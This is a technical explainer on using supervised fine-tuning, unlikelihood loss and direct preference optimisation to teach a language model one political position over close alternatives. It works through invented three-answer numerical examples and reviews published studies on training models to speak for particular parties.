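# Contrastive preference training for teaching language models to prefer one position over close alternatives

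## The training task and the terms it needs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents, then further train it on smaller sets of examples of how it should respond to people. Contrastive preference training is one form of this further training. Each example contains two responses to the same prompt, and the training raises the probability of one relative to the other. Developers mostly use it to make assistants more helpful or safer. They can also use it to teach a model to give one particular answer to a contested question, such as a party's view of school funding, rather than similar-sounding answers.

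A position is a stance on a question that a reader can tell apart from other stances, such as one party's view of one policy. Teaching a model a position means changing it so that it states that stance when asked, even if the question is worded differently from the training examples. This definition concerns only the model's output and doesn't require the model to believe anything. A developer may want the model to state one position to every user, or to switch between several according to a label in the prompt. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) did the latter in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*. Their prompt named a Swiss party and a language, and a single model had to answer for whichever party was named.

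Writing the position into the prompt is sometimes enough, with no need for training. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much emphasis eight Japanese and South Korean parties put on various issues in their manifestos. The models picked the right level out of four in 22.4% of cases, and in 95.6% when the prompt stated the correct levels. But that prompt contained the answer, and the study measured emphasis rather than stance. Training is most useful where nobody has written down the party's answer to the exact question a user will ask.

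### Why the close answers are the hard ones

An opposed answer is easy to spot because it says no where the target says yes. A close alternative is a different position whose wording and reasoning largely overlap with the target's, so a model can get nearly every sentence right and still end up with the wrong stance. For example, Stammbach and colleagues asked an older version of ChatGPT to answer as each of four Swiss parties whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. All four answers said yes and mentioned tuition vouchers for pupils from low-income families, which was close to the centre-left party's real view and far from the right-wing party's. For the centrist party, Die Mitte, the model that the researchers trained answered that funding matters, but not only for low-income families, which differs from the voucher answer by a single clause.

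Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this difficulty. They divided American politics into five positions with fine distinctions between them. On the left, for example, one position is "Ban fossil fuels immediately" and the other is a transition to renewable energy over a decade. They trained a separate copy of each of three small models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B) for each position, using ordinary fine-tuning with no rejected responses. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose axes run from -10 to 10, the progressive-left models scored 7.38 points away from the centrist models. They were only about one point from the other left-wing models on the economic axis, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

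Some of that is expected, because neighbouring positions are closer together and even a perfect set of models would show a smaller gap. A general left-right questionnaire is also poorly suited to distinguishing "now" from "within ten years". Still, a training method that appears to work on left against right may have done little to teach the distinction the developer cares about.

### From tokens to the probability of a response

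A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

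The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define it this way for a response *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x*:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If a three-token response has factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its probability is 0.10.

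Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the log-probability. This is the natural logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the factors. For the three tokens above, it is -0.69 - 0.92 - 0.69 = -2.30. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean higher probability.

A long response can have a very low total probability even when each of its tokens is likely. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the better response in a pair is usually the longer one, and that its length alone can make it look improbable. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives an average that removes this effect. But they warn that it is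 unclear how to generate text according to such averages, so a comparison based on them may not describe what the model writes. In this report, "log-probability" means the sum over all tokens in the response unless stated otherwise.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset. The developer chooses a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's probabilities come closer to what the developer wants, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Many researchers use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original parameters frozen and train only small added matrices. This allowed Paschalides and colleagues to run their experiments on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to reproduce example responses, and the data includes no examples of what to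 avoid. A preference loss instead compares two responses.

Those two responses come in a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The responses may be on-policy, meaning that the developer sampled them from the model under training, or they may come from another source, such as text that people wrote. In most preference datasets, "chosen" means that a rater liked the response better. When the goal is to teach a position, it means only that the response represents that position. Stammbach and colleagues, for example, paired a chosen comment by a candidate from the target party with a rejected comment by a candidate from another party, on the same question and in the same language. The rejected comment may be better written, because it was rejected only for its author's party.

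### An invented example

Suppose a model gets the Swiss question, whether the state should do more for equal schooling, and can give only three answers. The answers and numbers in this example are invented.

- **A**, the target: yes, with vouchers for poor families.
- **B**, the close alternative: yes, with more money for every school.
- **C**, a neutral non-answer: there are arguments on both sides.

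Before training, A and B each have a probability of 0.10, and C has 0.80. Each letter stands for every wording of that answer, which is a large simplification because real positions have countless wordings.

The model scores the answers using four adjustable numbers. Answers A and B share one, *s*, which stands for the feature "the state should act". Each answer also has its own number: *a* for vouchers, *b* for money to every school, and *c* for neutrality.

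score(A) = s + a

score(B) = s + b

score(C) = 2.08 + c

All four adjustable numbers start at zero, and the constant 2.08 (the logarithm of 8) gives C a higher starting score than A and B. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 1, 1 and 8, which give probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Raising *s* by one increases A and B to 0.20 each and lowers C to 0.60. Raising *a* by one instead increases A to 0.23 and lowers B to 0.09. A real model has billions of unlabeled parameters, but two answers that share most of their reasoning will also share much of the computation that produces them.

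The figure of 0.80 for the non-answer is realistic for some models and far too high for others. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a project that trained models to speak for political parties, found that answers slid back to a neutral tone under pressure, and attributes this to an ingrained "encyclopedic neutrality" in its base model. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referendum questions to nine leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of them when asked in German with a short summary, while DeepSeek V3.2 answered 46 of the 48. But *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that DeepSeek's assistant answered few questions about abortion, while GPT nearly always answered them, so whether a model answers seems to depend on the topic as well as the model.

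C also includes more than outright refusal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), five current models refused 1% to 10% of political requests, but in 27% to 42% of cases they added caveats or opposing arguments when the user had asked for only one side.

The low starting value for A is easier to defend. Barmettler also gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and all of them clustered in one narrow region. The flagship models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3% on average) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%). A developer who wants a particular party's view will therefore usually start with a model that has a different default.

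### Margin, probability and written answers

There are three ways to measure whether training has worked, and people easily mistake one for another.

The margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With A chosen and B rejected, it is zero at the start. In the example, the margin equals (s + a) - (s + b), or *a* - *b*. The shared feature cancels, and C doesn't appear in the formula, so the margin measures only the separation between the target and its close alternative. The margin, the target's own probability, and how often the target appears in the model's writing are three different quantities. The table gives the starting point and three possible results of training.

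| State of the model | A (target) | B (close) | C (neutral) | Margin | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | C |
| Wide margin, weaker target | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.08 | C |
| Stronger target, still behind C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | C |
| Target in the lead | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | A |

The model with the largest margin in the table also gives the target its lowest probability. B's probability has fallen tenfold and A's only slightly, so A is now eight times as probable as B, and all the probability they lost has gone to the non-answer. Of the adjustable numbers, *a* has risen by 1.04 and *b* has fallen by 1.04, but the shared feature *s* has fallen by 1.39, which lowers A's probability despite the rise in *a*. The target can therefore become less probable as the margin grows, but this example doesn't show whether a given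 loss would cause that.

This happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small model, on single prompts to prefer the answer "No" over "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point during training, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more probable. One-word answers from a 2024 model are very different from paragraphs about schools, but they show that the chosen response doesn't have to become more probable whenever the loss improves.

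Raising the target's probability may not change the written answers either. Many evaluations set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the program always selects the most probable token. If the target, A, has a probability of 0.30 and C has 0.65, the three-answer model gives C every time at temperature zero, even though A's probability has tripled. Random sampling would give A in about three out of ten answers.

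With real text, the training data contain one wording of the target, and the measured log-probability applies only to that wording. It can fall while other wordings of the same position become more probable, an outcome Razin and colleagues call benign. A falling log-probability is therefore a warning that has to be checked by reading the model's answers.

Chen and colleagues directly compared models' scores on fixed pairs with their written output. The score was ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a 2023 model, with a preference loss. At the best point in training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly, although the loss had been falling throughout. Moving a margin from -4 to -1 reduces the loss, but the rejected response is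 still more probable.

They also tracked the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the answers the model generates to a competitor's. Early in training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a theoretical reason to trust the win rate more than ranking accuracy. They prove that the only measures that respect both the judge's preferences and how often the model produces each response are forms of win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement because it is measured on fixed pairs of responses, and the model may almost never write either response in a pair.

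The choice of competitor matters a great deal when training a model on positions. Suppose the judge picks whichever of two answers is nearer to the target position, A, and the competitor gives only neutral non-answers. A model that always stated the close alternative, B, would win every comparison without ever stating A.

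## Why imitating the target answer also raises similar answers

The simplest way to teach a model answer A is supervised fine-tuning on many examples of A. This makes A more probable, but it often also raises the probability of a close alternative, B, even though B never appears in the training data. This happens partly because of the loss function and partly because similar answers have so much in common.

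### The loss and what it leaves out

For a prompt *x* and an example response *y* of *n* tokens, the SFT loss is the response's log-probability with the sign reversed:

L = -log P(y₁ | x) - log P(y₂ | x, y₁) - … - log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Researchers also call this the cross-entropy loss. It reaches zero only if the model gives the example a probability of one.

The training program lowers the loss by following its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. At any one point in the text, the rate for a token's score is:

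P(token) - 1, for the token that comes next in the example

P(token), for every other token

A gradient descent step therefore raises the example token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, point out that the SFT loss doesn't directly penalise tokens outside the example. Other tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities have to add up to one, and how much they lose depends on how probable they already are, not on how wrong they are. If the model gives "more money for every school" and a soup recipe equal probability as answers, SFT on the voucher answer treats them the same. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the opposite objection, that the loss disregards plausible alternatives to the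 observed response. Both objections apply when a developer is teaching a position, since the loss doesn't distinguish another wording of A from a wording of B.

Responses that begin with the same words also share a factor in their probabilities. Suppose A and B both open with "The state should do more, by" and then differ. SFT on A makes every token of that opening more likely, which helps both responses, and they compete directly only at the first token where they differ. If SFT raises the probability of the opening from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of B's next token from 0.5 to 0.3, B's probability up to that token rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

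### One training step on three answers

The same thing happens in the invented Swiss example. A and B start at 0.10 each, the neutral answer C starts at 0.80, and the scores of A and B both include the shared feature *s*.

Training on A pushes A's score up by 0.9, B's down by 0.1 and C's down by 0.8. With a step size of one, the answers' own numbers move by exactly those amounts, so *a* = 0.9, *b* = -0.1 and *c* = -0.8. The shared feature is part of two scores and receives both pushes, so it rises by 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. The new scores are:

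score(A) = 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7

score(B) = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7

score(C) = 2.08 - 0.8 = 1.28

Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.32. B has nearly doubled, although its own number went down.

Only part of B's gain comes from the shared feature. Without *s*, the same step would give 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52, so B would still have gained a little. C lost the most because it was the most probable wrong answer, and some of the probability it lost went to B.

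The margin did grow, from 0 to 1, so SFT has begun to separate the two answers. At temperature zero the model would now give A every time, but random sampling would still give B 18 times in a hundred, up from 10. Further steps on A change the picture:

| Steps of SFT on A | A (target) | B (close) | C (neutral) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
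| 2 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.10 |

B's probability peaks after the first step and returns to its starting value after the third. The push on the shared feature is (1 - P(A)) - P(B), which equals P(C), so it shrinks as the neutral answer C becomes less likely. After that, most of any further increase in P(A) has to come from a decrease in P(B).

Whether imitating A raises B also depends on where the model starts. If the close alternative B is already the model's default at 0.80, with A and C at 0.10 each, a single step on A lowers B to 0.52. The rise in B is therefore mainly a problem for models that start out neutral or favoring a third answer.

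### How much of an update carries over

A real model has far too many parameters to follow one by one, but two quantities summarise what happens to a pair of answers. Let g(A) be the gradient of A's log-probability with respect to all the parameters, and g(B) the same for B. A small SFT step of size η on A changes the two log-probabilities by approximately:

change in log P(A) = η × |g(A)|²

change in log P(B) = η × |g(A)| × |g(B)| × ρ

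The bars denote a gradient's length. ρ (rho) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposed. If the gradients have the same length, a step that raises A's log-probability by 1 raises B's by ρ.

If ρ = 0.9, an invented figure for two answers that share most of their sentences, then raising A's log-probability by 1 makes A 2.72 times as probable and B 2.46 times as probable. The margin between their log-probabilities grows by only 0.1. At that rate, if A and B started equally probable, A's log-probability would have to rise by 23 before A was ten times as probable as B.

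The rate would change during training, though, because ρ depends on the state of the model as well as on the answers. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.52 at the start and -0.25 after one step, which is why B falls on the second step. (The steps in that example are too large for the approximation to give the right sizes for the changes, but it gives the right signs.) An early rise in B is therefore weak evidence about where B will end up.

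An update can also carry over to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a more general formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024). The change at a second prompt is the product, in order, of a term that converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, a kernel, and the loss gradient at the trained example. The kernel is a table of numbers that measures how far the scores at the two prompts depend on the same parameters. The paper applies the formula only to the first token of a response, because whole sequences are much harder to handle. In principle, training on A for school vouchers could also make B-like answers more likely on a question about childcare that the developer never included.

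### What researchers saw in trained models

Hong and colleagues tested this in a small pilot. They trained OPT-350M, a 2022 model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected reply. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together during training, and the rejected replies were sometimes more probable than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues used this result to argue for adding a penalty on the rejected reply to the SFT loss, which is the idea behind odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

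The pilot doesn't show how much of the rise came from the general style and how much from the specific content. Both replies in HH-RLHF are an assistant's side of a conversation, so a model that has just learned to write like an assistant will assign both a higher probability. Hong and colleagues make a similar point when they say the loss guides the model into the right domain. Separating the effects of style and content would require a third kind of text for comparison, such as a reply to some other prompt. This uncertainty hardly weakens the result for a developer teaching a position, since two parties' answers to the same question share both style and content.

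Larger models behaved the same way. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained Pythia 1.4B and Mistral 7B on the preferred responses from two other datasets. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses rose in both models, and the margin between them mostly settled near zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a preference loss, produced a larger margin in each case.

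Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They trained three small coding models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 2,500 examples. Every 100 updates, they measured the models' confidence in 500 of those examples and in similar and worse variants of the code. They report that SFT raised confidence in the preferred response throughout training, and that this "naturally diminishes confidence in all other responses" because probabilities must sum to one.

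The reason they give isn't sufficient, because the other responses have to lose probability in total, but any one of them can gain, as B does in the first step of the example. Still, the two findings may be compatible. Yin and colleagues checked prompts that the models had trained on for several epochs (complete passes through the data), so the competition had time to take effect. Tajwar and colleagues checked new prompts, where the model couldn't have learned the exact response and could rely only on the general resemblance. If that is the explanation, SFT separates close answers sooner on the training questions than on the questions users will ask. This is a guess, since no experiment here varied it directly.

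### Spreading probability and concentrating it

Tajwar and colleagues also give a second reason why imitation separates answers slowly, which doesn't depend on shared features. They call supervised objectives "mode-covering" because they push up the probability of every good response at once. Contrastive losses and reinforcement learning are "mode-seeking", meaning they quickly move probability onto a few responses.

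Their analysis gives each response its own independent score. If *q* is the share that a response has in the target distribution and *p* its current probability, one supervised step changes its log-probability by:

η × (q - p) + a constant that is the same for all responses

Imitating the target raises two responses by the same amount if they are equally far below their target shares. The mode-seeking objective they compare it with favours whichever response is already more probable. DPO doesn't optimise that exact objective, but they show separately that it moves probability from rejected responses disproportionately to the most probable ones. That helps only if the most probable response is one the developer wants, and in a model that starts out neutral it may well be C.

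The formula also shows what SFT does with mixed data. Suppose a developer trains a model on comments by a party's candidates, and a fifth of the candidates hold B. A model that fits those data perfectly gives B a fifth of the time, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the examples in proportion.

To test whether contrastive training works better because it lowers the probability of dispreferred responses, Tajwar and colleagues built a toy problem in which each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and its correct reward was known. They trained one model only on the best of several sampled responses, and another the same way but with an added term that lowered the probability of dispreferred responses. With this term, the model did as well as one trained with a full contrastive loss. The two runs differ only in that term, so they give cleaner evidence than a comparison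 of SFT with DPO.

They then trained language models on artificial preferences about response length. When the preferred response was the shortest, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO clearly beat SFT. When the preferred response was the one closest to the average length, which the starting model already favoured, DPO and SFT did about equally well. So rejected responses help more when the model has to change more. These results are from 2024 and used small models, and length is a much simpler property than a political stance.

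### Five positions and their neighbours

The five-position SFT experiment by Paschalides and colleagues is closer to the task. It failed to separate the progressive left clearly from the ordinary left, perhaps partly because of how they built the data and trained the models.

The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians from the website OnTheIssues and sorted the politicians into five groups by the bills they had co-sponsored in Congress. GPT-4o then rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and wrote a neutral question for each. After cleaning, each position had between 2,093 (centre) and 6,843 (progressive left) question-and-answer pairs. In another exercise, the model ranked five statements, one from each position, with its own position's statement first.

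Training had two stages. The first produced a general left model, a general right model and a centre model. In the second, the progressive-left and left-wing versions were both trained from the general left model, and the two versions on the right from the general right model.

On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the fine-tuned centre models differed clearly from the left-wing models and from the right-wing models (p = 0.0003 for centre versus right). But the two right-hand positions were only 1.9 points apart on a 20-point scale, which could be chance (p = 0.17). Nolan's test, a ten-question quiz, also separated centre from left but did not separate either pair of close neighbours. The pairs that were not separated are exactly the ones that shared a first-stage model. They are also the closest pairs politically, so it is unclear whether the shared model or the political closeness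 mattered.

The ranking data may have made this problem worse. The researchers chose sets of five statements using a score that went up when distant positions contradicted each other and down when neighbouring positions did. This produces a clear spectrum, but it removes examples in which the progressive left and the ordinary left openly disagree, which are the examples from which a model could best learn the difference.

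Results on ranking were mixed. The researchers used a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, to compare how the models for different positions ranked the held-out statements. In the right-hand pair, the correlation for Llama-3 rose from 0.45 to 0.78 after fine-tuning, so the two models became harder to tell apart. In the left-hand pair, Llama-3's correlation rose slightly according to the paper's main text but fell from 0.77 to 0.51 according to its appendix. The main text also counts Mistral's 0.70 for the left-hand pair as good differentiation, although 0.70 means that the two models ranked the statements in much the same order. These figures make it hard to accept the paper's general claim that fine-tuning sharpens the distinction between neighbours.

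In the third test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the researchers placed the models on the same scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) as real members of Congress.

| Who voted | Progressive left | Left wing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real politicians (average) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Phi-2, prompt only | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
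| Mistral, prompt only | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3, prompt only | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Before fine-tuning, when the prompt named the position, all three progressive-left models scored close to real progressive-left politicians. After fine-tuning, when the prompt did not name it, they scored close to real left-wing politicians, who hold the neighbouring position. The gap between the two positions nearly vanished in Llama-3 but widened slightly in the other two models.

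This looks like a model learning the close alternative while training on the target, but a general drift towards the centre would explain the figures equally well, because the left-wing models moved that way too. When the prompt named the position again, Mistral's progressive-left score recovered most of the way, to 0.15, but Llama-3's did not. Paschalides and colleagues found that SFT had trouble separating neighbouring positions, but they trained no models on preference pairs, so their study doesn't show whether adding rejected answers would have solved the problem.

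### When imitation should be enough

SFT can still teach a political view. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) made a left-wing and a right-wing version of GPT-3.5 using only SFT. He trained the left-wing model on 34,434 passages (7.6 million tokens) from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, books by left-leaning writers, and answers generated by GPT-3.5. He trained the right-wing model on 31,848 passages (6.8 million tokens) from sources such as *National Review*. After two passes through the data, each model had moved to its intended side on the four political tests that Rozado plotted, with similar results on seven others. A third model, trained to reconcile the two sides, ended up nearer the middle.

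These positions are far apart, though, and the tests report only broad regions. Rozado notes that a score near the centre can come from consistently moderate views or from strong views on both sides that cancel out. A model could therefore get the right score and still give the wrong party's answer on half the questions. His result shows that imitation can move a model far from its default, but not that it can make the model choose the target position over close alternatives.

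SFT should be enough when the answers the developer wants to avoid have little in common with the target, as with left versus right. It should also be enough when the model already tends to give the target answer, and Tajwar and colleagues found little benefit from contrastive training in that case. If the model's main fault is that it doesn't take a side, imitation directly trains it to take one, and a little extra probability on B may be acceptable.

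Yin and colleagues note that an SFT loss of zero leaves no probability for any response other than the example. They therefore predicted that SFT alone would be enough for code whose quality a program can check, for example by running its tests, and that adding DPO would help where a better solution than the example might exist, such as a faster one. They report that experiments on six coding tasks supported both predictions. A party's official answer to a known question resembles the first case, because the developer already has the right answer.

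The resemblance is limited. A zero loss would leave the model able to produce only one wording of the answer, and nobody trains a model that far on purpose. The party's answer to a question it has never addressed isn't in the data. A developer can check whether imitation is working with fairly little work by writing out the close alternative for some held-out questions and tracking, during SFT, its log-probability and how often the model gives it. If these have risen and haven't come down by the end of training, more examples of A may not be the best remedy.

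## How losses on chosen and rejected responses separate them

SFT never shows the model the close alternative, so an obvious remedy is to show it and penalise it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to fix a different fault, the tendency of language models of the time to repeat themselves. When a model trained with only the imitation loss always wrote its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attributed the repetition to the imitation loss and added a penalty term to it.

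### Penalising the unwanted answer directly

At each point in the text, the unlikelihood loss combines the usual SFT term with a penalty on a token that shouldn't come next:

L = -log P(example token) - α × log(1 - P(unwanted token))

The penalty is zero when the unwanted token has no probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches one. The number α sets its weight. Welleck and colleagues penalised words that had already appeared in the text, except when the repeated word was correct.

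Their gradient analysis shows that with α = 1, if the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, a training step raises the score of every other token in the vocabulary, not just the example token. The penalty therefore moves the model away from one answer without directing it to a particular replacement. The SFT term provides that direction.

In the Swiss example, the penalty does very little. If A is the training example, B is the unwanted answer and α = 1, one step of size one gives probabilities of about 0.48 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.37 for C. SFT alone raised B from 0.10 to 0.18, so the penalty prevented only a quarter of the rise. The push against B is proportional to P(B) / (1 - P(B)), which is only 0.11 at the start. The penalty therefore barely pushes against an answer that is still improbable, even if the rest of the training is making it more probable.

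Long responses make this worse. A 100-token response may have a total probability of 0.00003, so the penalty on the whole response would also be about 0.00003. A developer could penalise individual tokens instead, but A and B share most of their words, so somebody would have to mark the few that make B the wrong answer.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler loss as a baseline, which raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so this loss can keep improving indefinitely as the rejected response becomes less likely. On summarisation and dialogue, the resulting models wrote mostly meaningless text, including one summary that consisted almost entirely of the word "when". Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to lowering the rejected response's probability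 without constraint. Their own loss, DPO, lowers it less strongly as the model learns the pair.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose between two responses. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives each response a reward *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers the first response to:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ - r₂)

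Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^-z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.50, and a reward difference of 2 gives 0.88. When the goal is to teach a position, the reward measures how well a response represents that position.

The next ingredient is what the developer wants from the trained model, which is a high reward without too much change from the reference model:

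average reward - β × KL(P, P_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P / P_ref) over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero if the trained and reference models are identical, and a larger β penalizes differences between them more heavily. Before DPO, developers usually did this kind of training in two stages. They trained a separate model to predict rewards, then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

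This objective has an exact solution:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.2 multiplies a response's weight by e², or about 7.4. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response, so nobody can use the solution directly.

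Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving for the reward instead:

r(y) = β × log(P*(y) / P_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The first term is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the response has become than it was in the reference model. The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

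L = -log σ(β × d)

d = log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) - log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))

The log-ratio difference *d* is also the model's current margin minus the reference model's margin. Training requires only four log-probabilities for each pair, with no separate reward model and no sampling.

### The weight on each pair

With g(y) again standing for the gradient of a response's log-probability, the gradient of the DPO loss is:

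-β × σ(-β × d) × [g(chosen) - g(rejected)]

A descent step moves against this gradient, so it raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The factor β × σ(-β × d) is the weight on the pair. For example, if β is 0.1 and *d* is 2, then β × d is 0.2 and σ(0.2) is 0.55. The loss is -log 0.55, or 0.598, and the weight is 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.045. Other values of *d* give:

| Log-ratio difference *d* | Loss | Weight on the pair |
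|---|---|---|
| -20 | 2.127 | 0.088 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

With β = 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues used, the weight falls slowly. At *d* = 2, the chosen response has become 7.4 times as probable relative to the rejected one, but the weight has dropped by only a tenth. For summarisation they used β = 0.5, which makes the weight fall to a quarter of its starting value at *d* = 4 instead of 20. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

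### What the subtraction cancels

The difference between the two gradients is what makes DPO suitable for close alternatives. In the Swiss example, the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the four adjustable numbers are:

g(A): *s* 0.8, *a* 0.9, *b* -0.1, *c* -0.8

g(B): *s* 0.8, *a* -0.1, *b* 0.9, *c* -0.8

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 for *a*, -1 for *b*, and zero for both *s* and *c*. The shared feature "the state should act", which SFT on A pushed up by 0.8, no longer moves because raising it would help both answers equally.

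Gradients also cancel in a real model. If both responses open with "The state should do more, by", those tokens have the same probabilities in both, so their gradients cancel completely. After the first difference, identical words follow different text, so their gradients cancel only to the extent that the model processes the two contexts similarly.

The size of the effect depends on the gradient cosine ρ. Suppose again that ρ is 0.9 and the gradients have equal lengths. If an SFT step raises A's log-probability by 1, a step of the same size along the difference between the two gradients raises it by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1. At these rates, DPO has to raise A's log-probability by only 1.15 and lower B's by the same amount to make A ten times as probable as B, whereas SFT had to raise A's by 23. The two changes are equal because the gradients have equal lengths. If B's gradient is sufficiently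 longer than A's, A becomes less probable too, which is called likelihood displacement.

The cancellation also has a drawback, because the neutral answer C drops out along with the shared feature. The table compares single steps in the three-answer example. The contrastive step raises *a* by one and lowers *b* by one, so *d* is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.598, as calculated above.

| Training from the starting point | A (target) | B (close) | C (neutral) | Margin |
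|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One SFT step on A | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| One unlikelihood step | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| One contrastive step, A over B | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| One SFT step, then one contrastive step | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 3.00 |

The contrastive step nearly eliminates the close alternative, but the model would still give the non-answer almost three times out of four. More contrastive steps would eventually fix this in the example, since A overtakes C once *a* passes 2.08, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. Probabilities of 0.25, 0.03 and 0.72 for A, B and C give exactly the same DPO loss as 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49, or 0.11, 0.01 and 0.88, because A is 7.4 times as probable as B in all three cases. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that DPO controls the ratio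 between the two responses but doesn't keep either one's probability near its reference value.

Yin and colleagues show an extreme case of this with another three-response example. Their reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3, the rejected response 0.2 and a third response 0.5. A model that changes these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though the chosen response has become less probable and most of the probability is now on the third response, which was not in any pair.

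This is a good reason to keep an SFT stage before the preference loss, or an SFT term alongside it. In the example, SFT moves probability from C, mostly to the target A, and the contrastive step then removes most of the close alternative's probability. Together they raise A's probability to 0.77, which neither step achieves alone.

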